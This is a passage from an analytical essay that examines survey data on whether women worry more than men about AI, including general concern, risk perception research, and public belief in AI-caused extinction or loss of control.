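English is the main language in only four of the 25 countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia), so if "many" is right, the gap must extend beyond them. It is less clear how large the gap is elsewhere, or how many countries have it. The largest gender difference that Poushter and colleagues single out in a non-English-speaking country concerns familiarity: 49% of men and 27% of women in Hungary had heard a lot about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) slightly overstated the findings in reporting that men "across the globe" were more likely to be aware of AI and excited about it, since Pew found the difference in awareness in only about half the countries.

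Differences between countries can be larger than the difference between the sexes. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Even if all the concerned South Koreans had been women, only about a third of South Korean women would have been mainly concerned, roughly the same share as among British men. This is a reason to be wary of any theory that treats worry about AI as characteristic of one sex.

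### Worry about something else

Defenders of the thesis can reply that none of these questions mentions catastrophe. Pew asked about AI's effect on "society" and its use in "daily life". King's College London asked about "humanity", which sounds closer, but its survey was mostly about jobs. Some respondents may have had extinction in mind, but the wording doesn't distinguish them from those who were thinking about unemployment.

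Salon describes an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned from data on mostly male applicants and marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges or teams. A woman who expects more of that can tell Pew that AI will be bad for society without believing that it will kill anyone. The Sociable argues that women and minorities had long warned about the dangers of AI, but nobody listened until white men were worried. On this view, as on Crawford's, women are responding to actual harms, and the poll results fit the male-fantasy claim fairly well.

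Some of the widest gaps in the 2021 survey involved concrete uses of AI. Pew Research Center found that 54% of women and 35% of men would feel uncomfortable sharing the road with driverless cars, a gap of 19 points. It also found that 43% of women and 27% of men were very or somewhat concerned about AI programs that diagnose medical problems. Both gaps are more than twice as large as the 7-point gap in negative expectations for society in February 2026, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. A car that misjudges a junction or a program that misses a tumour has not escaped human control in the sense that AI catastrophe stories describe.

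This reply defeats the three-line argument by showing that lines 1 and 2 are about different fears, but the surveys are still relevant. In the Clearer Thinking study, worries about different AI issues had an average correlation of 0.48. Suppose that general concern and worry about extinction are also correlated at 0.48, and that being a woman affects worry about extinction only by raising general concern. We would then expect a 15-point gap in general concern, like the British one, to come with a gap of about 7 points in worry about extinction. Both assumptions are shaky, but a defender of the claim still can't treat the two worries as unrelated.

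If women's concern is about hiring tools and driverless cars, as the defender replies, the gender gap in worry should shrink or disappear when pollsters ask how likely AI is to end humanity. Surveys that ask about extinction can test this.

### Frightened audiences

A defender can also attack line 1, because a story written by men can frighten women. Suppose that men write every advertisement for burglar alarms and fill them with masked intruders they have imagined. Women who live alone might find the advertisements more frightening than the copywriters do. Their fear would be evidence about the audience, not about where the men got their idea of a burglar or how many burglaries there are.

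If Kielos-Marçal is right that powerful men project their own wish to dominate onto AI, women might well find the resulting stories alarming. Perhaps they would be more alarmed than those men, if they have more experience of being dominated. The claims about the stories' authorship and content are both compatible with any level of fear among women.

The claim that AI catastrophe stories appeal more to men is less secure. A finding that the stories convince women just as much would count against it. Such a finding would do little to weaken Kielos-Marçal's argument, which is about what men imagine, but it would matter more to anyone who says that the public's fear of AI is itself a male phenomenon. Even the surveys of general concern are some evidence against that crude version.

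Another weakness of line 1 is that a fantasy needn't make the person who has it more afraid. The New Statesman attributes the superhero complex of "geeky men" to a thirst for recognition that they can't get in real life. A man who pictures himself saving the world from machines might find the prospect exciting, and might well tell a pollster that he was more excited than concerned about AI. In the three-line argument, his answer would count as evidence against the thesis, even though he fits its description.

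There may also be too few such men to affect a national poll. If one man in fifty has the fantasy, and it alarms all of them about AI, they add at most 2 points to the share of men who give a negative answer. That effect would be easy to miss when the share of women is 7 points higher. One in fifty is probably too high, since the critics mostly write about technology billionaires, philosophers and a prime minister.

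These replies protect most of the thesis from the polls, but a defender who uses them can't go back to citing men's alarm as support if a later survey finds men more alarmed.

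## The case that the gap reflects attitudes to risk in general

Women in Pew's 2021 survey were less positive than men about technology as a whole, which suggests that their greater worry about AI may not be specific to AI. Women tend to rate most hazards as riskier than men do, so polls about almost any danger should find women more worried. On this view, a gender gap on AI, like one on pesticides, reveals little about the hazard itself.

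### Women, men and 25 hazards

The classic evidence is a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans, reported in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994). Respondents rated the risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public, from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"). For every hazard, more women than men chose "high". Women's ratings averaged 3.1 across all the hazards, and men's averaged 2.9.

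This difference is consistent but not large. Sex accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's overall ratings, so most of the variation was within each sex. Flynn and colleagues also cite a Canadian study in which women gave higher ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, the exception being heart pacemakers. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) cites eleven publications, including Davidson and Freudenburg's 1996 review of research on gender and environmental concern, as evidence that women worry more than men and minorities more than whites. The dangers in that literature include pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat.

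The table gives the average ratings from the 1994 paper for seven of the hazards.

| Hazard | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette smoking | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Suntanning | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Ozone depletion | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Climate change | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| High-voltage power lines | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Food irradiation | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Computer screens | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

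Smoking, suntanning, ozone depletion and climate change were all serious hazards in 1993, while decades of research have not borne out the fears about power lines, irradiated food or radiation from computer screens. The gender gap was about the same size in both groups, so picking the hazards with the widest gaps would have identified the real dangers no better than chance. The ratings themselves were more informative, since men and women both put smoking near the top and computer screens near the bottom.

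### The white male effect

Flynn and colleagues divided the sample by race as well as sex. White men gave lower risk ratings than white women on all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. Researchers now call this pattern the white male effect.

To find out which white men accounted for the difference, Flynn and colleagues set aside those with the lowest overall risk ratings, one at a time, until the remaining white men had the same average as everybody else. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, though later papers usually say 30% or a third. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest of the sample. They were also more likely to trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants (63%, against 40% of the others). Half of them opposed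 letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among everyone else.

Most white men may see risk as women do, with a minority who see very little risk lowering the average, or white men in general may rate everything a little lower. The procedure would find a low-scoring minority in either case, because removing enough low scorers from any group with a lower average will eventually make the averages match. In the paper, 15% of white women, 16% of nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women scored in the same low range. White men clearly differ from the others, but a general shift among them would also produce these figures.

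The evidence that nonwhite men and women saw risks alike is also limited, because the survey included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible on a four-point scale, a gap between these two groups would have to exceed roughly 0.2 points to be statistically significant. The average gender gap in the whole sample was about that size, so the survey could easily have missed a similar gap among nonwhite respondents.

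The racial comparison helps to choose between explanations. Some researchers had suggested that women worry more because they give birth and learn to look after others. Flynn and colleagues reply that this should apply to women of every race. They suggest that white men may worry less because they run many of the activities that cause the risks and profit from them, while people with less power are more vulnerable, though their data couldn't fully test this. Controlling for income, education, politics and having children at home hardly changed the effect, which suggests that these differences aren't the main cause.

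The original discovery was also an accident. Slovic told Science News' *Risky Business* that his team "just happened to run the data by race and gender". Patterns found this way often fail to reappear, so it was important to follow up. *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, by Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), surveyed 1,204 American adults and found that white men's views of risk again differed from those of other groups. But it concluded that the pattern was more complex than it had first seemed. According to Kahan and colleagues, it also found that Asian men resembled white men in their views of some risks, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to whiteness alone.

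Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested part of the power explanation by asking people how vulnerable they felt and whether they thought environmental risks were unfairly distributed. Their answers helped predict how risky they thought the hazards were. But as Kahan and colleagues point out, sex and race still made a difference after the researchers accounted for these attitudes.

### Protecting one's standing

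Kahan and colleagues proposed instead that people tend to doubt claims that an activity is dangerous when their standing in the groups they belong to depends on that activity. For example, a man's neighbours may respect him as a hunter and as the person who would protect his family. If he accepts that guns endanger their owners, he has to see his own role as a threat to the household. This gives him a reason to find fault with the statistics, and he may do so sincerely. The final version of the paper, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), calls this identity-protective cognition.

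Kahan and colleagues tested the idea in a telephone survey of about 1,800 Americans. One scale measured whether respondents preferred a society with clear ranks or an equal one, and another measured whether they thought people should fend for themselves or depend on each other. Respondents then judged the dangers of environmental hazards, guns and abortion. The researchers report that sex and race influenced risk perception only in combination with particular worldviews, and that the white male effect came from men who favoured both hierarchy and individualism.

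If this is right, women have no general tendency to be cautious, and who worries about an alleged danger depends on whose way of life it would discredit. The Cultural Cognition Project argued in a later post (2012) that men look more tolerant of risk only if we leave out "the sorts of things that scare the pants off of white men", such as the harm that high business taxes might do to society. Men might well worry more than women about a list of hazards made up of taxes and regulations.

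I doubt that identity explains the gender gap for every item on the 1994 list. Women also rated storms and floods higher than men did (2.8 against 2.5), and I doubt that anyone's status depends on storms being harmless. I would expect identity to matter most for guns, abortion and the environment, which are among the most politically divisive subjects in America.

AI doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Conservatives were overrepresented among the white men who saw little risk in 1993. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which more conservative respondents saw *more* risk in driverless cars and in AI for medical diagnosis, while men still saw less risk than women.

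Identity-protective cognition also gives little support to people who use the polls against the male-fantasy thesis. Cave argued that men whose standing rests on their intelligence would fear a machine cleverer than they are, which is very close to what Kahan and colleagues would call a threat to status. But their theory could equally predict that a man who has made his fortune from AI will dismiss the danger. Unless we specify beforehand which kind of status a man is protecting, the theory can explain either reaction.

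### The gamble and the job forecast

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues applied the risk explanation to AI in *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Their data came from 3,049 Americans and Canadians on YouGov's opt-in panel in November 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

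Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so on average neither men nor women agreed that the risks were greater. Women's average score was about 11% higher than men's. *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) described this as women being about 11% "more likely" to think the risks were greater, which is not the same thing. The gap of 0.49 points is about 5% of the scale, compared with about 7% for the average gap of 0.2 on the 1994 survey's four-point scale. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that AI divides men and women unusually sharply. Magistro compared the gap to the one in attitudes to international trade, where women are more protectionist.

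The team used a single question to measure risk orientation, meaning how willing people are to accept uncertain outcomes. They asked whether people would prefer a guaranteed $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,000 and a 50% chance of nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the guaranteed money indicates a dislike of risk. More women than men chose it. Men and women who chose the gamble thought AI was about equally risky, and a clear gender gap appeared only among people who chose the guaranteed money.

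That result supports the risk explanation, but it also limits it. If women worried more about AI only because more of them dislike gambling, men and women who made the same choice should give similar answers about AI. Those who took the safe option did not. Some invented numbers show what this means for the overall gap. Suppose that 70% of women and 55% of men take the guaranteed money. Everyone who gambles rates AI's risk at 4.0, while the cautious women rate it at 5.2 and the cautious men at 4.7. Then:

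- women's average is 0.70 × 5.2 + 0.30 × 4.0 = 4.84
- men's average is 0.55 × 4.7 + 0.45 × 4.0 ≈ 4.39
- if women gambled as often as men, their average would be 0.55 × 5.2 + 0.45 × 4.0 = 4.66

The gap would shrink from about 0.45 to 0.27, so more than half of it would remain. A better measure of risk orientation might account for more of the gap, because a question with two answers can't measure how strongly people dislike risk. A woman who takes the $1,000 may dislike it more than a man who does the same.

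The abstract names risk aversion and exposure to AI-related risks as the "two key drivers" of the gap. Neither the abstract nor the press coverage gives how much of the 0.49-point gap each one explains, so the finding does not support the claim that risk aversion explains most of it.

An experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence about cause. Respondents read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that this would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported the company about equally. When the chance was only 30%, support fell to 2.98 out of 5 among men and 2.63 among women.

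Magistro concluded that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment shows that women's support depends more on the forecast than men's does. But a 30% chance of more jobs is both worse and less certain than a guarantee. It is also less uncertain than a 50% chance, because the reader can be fairly confident that jobs won't increase. The result would look the same if women were no more averse to uncertainty than men but cared more about job losses. To separate these explanations, researchers could offer a certain gain of 100 jobs and an even chance of 200 or none, as the question about money did.

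ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women supported government regulation more strongly when job losses looked likely, while men's support hardly changed. This result also fits both readings.

None of these questions asked about catastrophe. Respondents seem to have taken the survey that *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes, which had the same panel, countries and month. They first watched a short video of an employee using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing a press release, then considered how AI would affect a firm's profits, prices and workers. When they described AI's risks in their own words, some mentioned losing control of the technology. But because the survey first directed their attention to AI in the workplace, it isn't a good way to find out how many people expect extinction.

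### Jobs and other kinds of exposure

The other half of the PNAS Nexus explanation is risk exposure, or how likely a person is to suffer the harm. Women hold more of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI might replace, and fewer of the technical jobs it might make more valuable. A receptionist and a programmer with the same attitude to risk could therefore give different answers and both be right about their own prospects.

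Exposure to AI is difficult to measure. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers used education and occupation as stand-ins, assuming that educated workers can adapt more easily. People with degrees did think AI less risky. But Hedrih also notes that women are rapidly overtaking men in higher education. If having a degree protects people from AI, that trend should make women less exposed, so an explanation based on exposure has to rely on the kinds of jobs women do.

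The evidence that jobs explain the gap is mixed. Among people without a university degree, women's work was more exposed to automation than men's. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did, whether their jobs were at risk of automation or stood to benefit from AI. The gap also remained among graduates. *Exploring Nurses' Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, a study of Greek nurses, found that men were more accepting of AI than women, even after controlling for digital skills. Male and female nurses may do somewhat different work, but their exposure surely differs less than that of a receptionist and a programmer.

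Research on AI anxiety complicates both halves of the explanation, because it measures separately the kinds of worry that a general question combines. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares men and women on nine scales in a sample of 1,151 people. Men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing their jobs (2.95 against 2.83) and more anxious about interacting with it (2.91 against 2.70). Women scored higher on "technoparanoia" (3.49 against 3.27) and on fear of a "cybernetic revolt" (3.10 against 2.95).

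If women worried more mainly because they are more exposed to job loss, they should score higher on the job scale. If they were more anxious about every risk, men would not score higher on any scale. But the differences are small, and the one on cybernetic revolt is barely statistically significant. With nine scales, one result that strong would occur fairly often by chance. Still, it is at least a hint that women's extra worry isn't limited to practical matters such as employment.

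### Familiarity with AI

People often fear what is unfamiliar, and women have been slower to take up AI tools. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women were more anxious about AI, used it less and thought they knew less about it. If unfamiliarity caused the worry, the gender gap should close as women start using chatbots.

Pew found that 39% of men and 28% of women used chatbots in 2024. By 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, so the gap had fallen from 11 points to 3. It narrowed faster than Carnegie California (2025) expected when it warned that adoption gaps might last longer than people hoped. Yet in 2026 men were still 11 points more likely than women to expect AI to be good for society.

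A difference of 3 points in use can't by itself produce a difference of 11 points in optimism. Even if every chatbot user were an optimist and every non-user were not, men would be only 3 points more optimistic. More men than women use chatbots daily, and more men have heard a lot about AI, so heavy use might explain more than this calculation allows. But in Pew's figures, how much people had heard about AI explained only about 1 point of the difference in optimism.

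Technical knowledge doesn't remove gender differences either. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a study of engineering and information technology students in Jordan, found that gender accounted for about 5% of the variation in AI anxiety after controlling for field of study. Flynn and colleagues cite an older finding that women who were physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did, a difference that a poor understanding of physics can hardly explain.

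Women may use AI less because they worry about it, rather than worry about it because they use it less. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed two waves of a British government survey, with 9,172 respondents in 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and views of AI's risks to society predicted use more strongly among women than among men.

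The survey questioned different people in each wave, so it can't show which came first for any individual. Stephany and Duszynski tried to address this by matching similar people across the two years. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a larger increase in use among women than among men. We would expect this if attitudes affect use, but something else could affect both, such as a new job where colleagues like AI.

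### Whether men are too calm

All of these explanations try to account for why women worry so much. A feminist critic can object that this treats men's level of worry as normal. Flynn and colleagues made a similar point in 1994, noting that earlier researchers had looked for whatever made women unwilling to accept the risks that experts recommended, and that those experts were mostly white men. A contributor to Stanford Social Innovation Review prefers to call women "risk aware" rather than risk-averse, and Stephany and Duszynski argue that men's lower concern about AI shouldn't be the benchmark.

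The white male effect gives this reading some support. If white men are the group that differs from everyone else, their greater trust in the people who run dangerous technologies is a plausible part of the explanation. Trust isn't always a mistake. Men who worried less than women were closer to the truth about power lines but further from it about suntanning. We have to look at what AI does to find out whether men are too calm about it or women too anxious.

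Some of AI's harms fall more heavily on women. Euronews (2026) lists redundancy at work and sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. A woman who worries about deepfakes because she is more likely to be targeted isn't showing a general dislike of risk, and a man may worry less just because he knows he is safer. Differences in exposure would also explain why the size of the gap varies so much with the question. West's *AI Poses Disproportionate Risks to Women* cites a survey in which 53% of women and 26% of men said they wouldn't let their children use AI products. That 27-point gap is much wider than those on AI's overall effect on society, though it may reflect who looks after the children as much as who is in danger.

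Greater exposure doesn't fully explain women's concern about online harms, however. Stephany and Duszynski cite research by Enock and colleagues (2024), who found that women were more afraid of such harms than men even though the two groups had similar exposure. Women may expect worse consequences from the same kind of incident, or they may be more cautious in general, and we can't tell which from a count of incidents.

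The exposure explanation doesn't apply to extinction. An AI that killed everyone would kill men and women alike, so being more likely to be targeted by deepfakes or holding a clerical job gives a woman no special reason to think extinction probable. A general dislike of risk might make her worry more about extinction, but it wouldn't necessarily make her think it more likely.

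## Whether women are more likely than men to fear human extinction from AI

Anyone who cites the polls against the male-fantasy thesis should expect women to fear extinction from AI more than men do. A defender of the thesis who says that women are thinking of scams and hiring tools when they report worry about AI should expect the gender gap to shrink or disappear when the question is about extinction. If women are more cautious than men about most hazards, they should be more concerned about extinction from any cause, including nuclear war or an asteroid.

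Pollsters have asked about human extinction from AI many times, but few of their reports compare men's and women's answers. In most of the reports that do, pollsters had asked about something close to belief in extinction rather than the belief itself.

### Concern about extinction

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) has the largest sample, with 20,810 American adults surveyed in April. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A comparison of men and women at the time, made by eye without statistical tests, found no meaningful difference. If about half the sample were women, a gap larger than about 1.4 points would exceed sampling error, before weighting. Someone reading a chart might miss a gap of 2 or 3 points, but would probably notice the gaps of 7 to 15 points found in surveys of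 general concern.

Those figures are the best sign that the gap shrinks when the question names extinction, so a proper test of them would be valuable. Respondents had just answered two other questions about AI, one of which mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and this may have influenced their answers. Later that month YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people without asking those questions first, and again 46% were concerned. The earlier questions therefore had little effect on the total, though they could still have affected men and women differently.

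In the smaller poll, only 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. This is inconsistent, because anyone with the narrower concern should also have the broader one. Naming a particular cause seems to produce some of the concern that pollsters measure. If women and men respond differently to a named danger, a poll could show a gender gap in concern even if their beliefs are the same.

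Concern has fluctuated since then. YouGov repeated the question in November 2023 and found 43% concerned, while the share who were not concerned at all had grown from 17% to 23%. According to YouGov (2025), 37% were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were concerned. YouGov's articles on these polls do not compare men's and women's fear of extinction, though they do compare age groups, political parties or people who have worked in technology. The 2025 article does compare how men and women use AI (38% of men and 24% of women had used it to amuse themselves).

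To avoid the ambiguity of "concerned", Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how much they worried about AI in daily life and, separately, how likely they thought extinction was. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, with relatively little variation between demographic groups. Women were more pessimistic than men about AI's effects, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, but women's pessimism did not clearly translate into more everyday worry.

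People's worry in that poll was less closely related to whether they expected extinction than to whether they expected AI to do more harm than good. The researchers suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell more on problems they can prepare for. This finding is roughly what we would expect if women's extra concern is mostly about ordinary harms.

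### Belief that it will happen

The better test of the appeal claim is how likely people think extinction is. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Older people were less likely to expect it. The report doesn't mention a difference between men and women on this question, although it describes one on five others: a pause, regulation, expected harm, superhuman AI and the most likely causes of extinction. The researchers would probably have mentioned a large gap here too, so the omission is weak evidence that there wasn't one. There could still be a small gap.

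In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say zero. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 26%. The only demographic difference the report describes is by age, on a different question.

Answers this lopsided make it hard to say which sex is "more convinced". If every woman put the chance of extinction at 15%, while six men in ten put it at 1% and the other four at 45%, the men's mean would be higher than the women's (about 19%), but their median would be much lower (1%). Such a survey could be cited for a headline that men fear extinction more or for one that women do. If a few men are very alarmed and many are dismissive, as the critics' portraits of technology billionaires might suggest,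 that split won't be visible in a single summary figure.

Later polls have produced higher and lower totals, depending on the question. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Of these adults, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The "likely" and "unlikely" answers add up to 100%, so the results include no "not sure" answers. Since women tend to give that answer more often than men, making them choose could widen, close or reverse the gender gap, depending on which way they lean.

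In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction was likely, about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure. The Argument, the magazine that ran the poll, gives the full breakdowns only to paying subscribers, so no gender split is public.

### Doubts about superhuman AI

Most AI catastrophe stories involve an AI that is smarter than people. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become smarter than people, and that 15% thought it not at all likely. Women were more sceptical than men that this would happen. The researchers found this interesting because women were more in favour of a pause.

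The two attitudes are compatible. Carla, the invented receptionist, could think superhuman AI impossible and still want a pause. But women's greater doubt does give a reason to expect *less* extinction belief among them. Suppose that men put the chance of superhuman AI at 70% and women at 60%, and that both think AI could destroy humanity only if it became superhuman. If both also think that a superhuman AI would have a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of extinction works out as follows:

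- for men, 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%
- for women, 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%

The gap is small because scepticism about one step lowers the final estimate only in proportion. Women would close the gap if they were slightly more pessimistic about the later step. For example, if they put the chance of a superhuman AI destroying humanity at 24%, their final estimate would be 14.4%, slightly above the men's. Such pessimism is plausible, since women in the same poll expected more harm from AI.

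The finding is also more than three years old, and public opinion about machine intelligence has probably changed since. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 19% of Americans said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this would likely happen eventually. YouGov's article doesn't compare men's and women's answers, so it is unclear whether women remain more doubtful than men.

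### Choosing between causes of extinction

Some pollsters ask people to choose the most likely causes of extinction instead of rating each one. Men tend to choose AI more often than women in these polls, but the question format may explain the difference.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick a single cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named threats with 4%. An estimated 6% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Men differed from women in much the same way that Republicans differed from Democrats, so men were probably a little more likely than women to pick AI, though the report's text doesn't give the figures. However, the resemblance between men and Republicans may mainly reflect their answers on climate change and nuclear war. Those threats showed the clearest party difference, with Democrats choosing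 climate change far more often and Republicans leaning towards nuclear war.

Asking people to pick one cause can also create a gap between men and women whose beliefs about AI are identical. Suppose that ten out of 100 men and ten out of 100 women think AI has a one-in-five chance of ending humanity. If six of those women but only three of those men think climate change is even more dangerous, four women and seven men will pick AI. The researchers suspected a similar effect among Republicans, some of whom seemed to choose AI because they weren't choosing climate change.

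In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list. The researchers estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Men were reliably more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons and less likely to mention climate change. Men also tended to mention AI more, but the researchers said it was quite possible that the difference was negligible or zero. When only about 9% of people give an answer, a sample of this size can't reliably detect a gap between men and women smaller than about 3 percentage points.

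Answers to an open-ended question also depend partly on what comes to mind. About 17% of people picked AI when YouGov included it in a list, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Some people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, and others may keep the idea to themselves because they think it sounds silly. If British men, like American men, have heard more about AI than women have, they could mention it more often without thinking it any more dangerous.

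YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022) reports results by sex, but not on AI alone. YouGov asked 1,747 British adults whether an extinction event was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. Among men, 31% chose technology, compared with 24% of women. Sampling error would not easily explain that 7-point gap, but nuclear weapons could account for all of it, since British men also mentioned them more often than women did in 2024. The same share of each sex (51%) chose an environmental cause. Women were instead more likely to say they didn't know (25%, compared with 18% of men).

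### Superintelligence and loss of control

In October 2025, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate sixteen worries, including superintelligence. Participants read that a superintelligent AI might gain the power to shape civilisation in ways harmful to humanity. About half also read a longer description, which warned that losing control of such an AI could end all life on Earth. This worry is close to an AI catastrophe story, and participants ranked it thirteenth of the sixteen.

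Averaged across all sixteen issues, women's concern was about a quarter of a point higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 4. Being a woman also correlated with concern about autonomous weapons and inequality (0.17 for each). The only trait Travis M. listed for superintelligence was spirituality.

Men and women may still have differed in how concerned they were about superintelligence, because Travis M. listed a correlation only if it was statistically significant and larger than 0.15. With equal numbers of men and women, a correlation of 0.15 means that the averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Travis M. could therefore have found a gap as large as many of those in general concern and not listed it.

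The small sample adds to the uncertainty. If the sample correlation had been 0.15, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.24. That range includes the 0.17 for autonomous weapons, so the study can't show that superintelligence differs from weapons in this respect.

Superintelligence was also one of fourteen issues with no listed gender correlation, a group that includes scams, deepfakes and job losses. Women must have been more concerned than men about at least some of these, because the average gap of 0.25 points across all sixteen issues adds up to 4 points. Even if autonomous weapons and inequality accounted for half a point each, the other fourteen would account for 3 points, or about 0.2 each. The gap for superintelligence could be above or below that average, but the missing correlation is no reason to assume it was zero.

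AIPI's June 2026 poll is more informative because the same people answered questions about general concern and about losing control. AIPI is an advocacy group whose wording often emphasises danger, but that matters less for comparing men with women than for judging the totals. The table gives the percentage of each sex who chose each answer.

| Answer | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
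| Mostly concerned about AI | 23 | 44 | +21 |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 47 | 65 | +18 |
| Ban more powerful systems for now, rather than have no regulation | 58 | 68 | +10 |
| Ban them for now, rather than require safety measures | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Losing control of AI is a serious risk, and Congress should address it | 84 | 83 | −1 |
| Companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it | 83 | 82 | −1 |
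| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 87 | 85 | −2 |
| Support government safety testing of AI models | 64 | 55 | −9 |
| Support shared international safety standards | 62 | 48 | −14 |

The 21-point gap in strong concern is well beyond sampling error, but it disappears on questions about losing control. This could be partly because nearly everyone agreed with the statements about control, which left little room for a gap, though still some. If we again treat attitudes as a bell curve and assume the same shift between men and women as on general concern (47% of men, 65% of women), men's 84% on loss of control would correspond to about 93% of women, but the actual figure for women was 83%.

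This is partly because more women were unsure. On loss of control, 8% of men and 5% of women disagreed, while 8% of men and 11% of women were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 94% of women and 91% of men agreed, a gap of 3 points compared with the 6 or so expected from the bell curve. On smarter-than-human AI, men were twice as likely as women to disagree (10% against 5%). A gender gap therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the gap in general concern.

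Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably agree that loss of control is a serious risk. The answers show that concern about control is as common among men as among women, but not how likely either sex thinks a catastrophe is.

The last two rows complicate the 2023 finding that women are more supportive of regulation. Men were more likely to support safety testing and international standards. Almost equal shares of men (22%) and women (23%) opposed testing, and the rest of the gap in support came from women being unsure more often. AIPI gave arguments for and against both policies, which may have left more women than men undecided. The 10-point gap on a temporary ban appeared only when the alternative was no regulation, which 26% of men and 10% of women preferred. Support for a ban is therefore a poor substitute for a direct question about extinction.

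### From concern to belief

The table below shows the direction of the gap on each type of question. "Not compared" means the published article or summary doesn't compare men with women on that question.

| Question type | Survey | Date | Sample | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction from AI | YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | None obvious by eye; no statistical test |
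| Concern about extinction from AI | YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 US citizens | Not compared |
| Concern about extinction from any technology | YouGov | February–March 2026 | 2,177 US citizens | Not compared |
| Concern about superintelligence | Travis M. | October 2025 | 403 US participants | None listed, but a moderate gap could be missing |
| Serious risk of losing control | AIPI | June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | None |
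| AI will surpass human intelligence | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Men more likely to expect it |
| Single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Men probably slightly more likely to pick AI |
| Causes of extinction, unprompted | Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Leans towards men; possibly none |
| Technology or environment as the cause | YouGov | 2022 | 1,747 British adults | Men more likely to say technology, including nuclear weapons |
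| Likelihood of extinction from AI | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | None mentioned |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI | YouGov | April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Not compared |
| Percentage chance of extinction by 2100 | Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | None mentioned |
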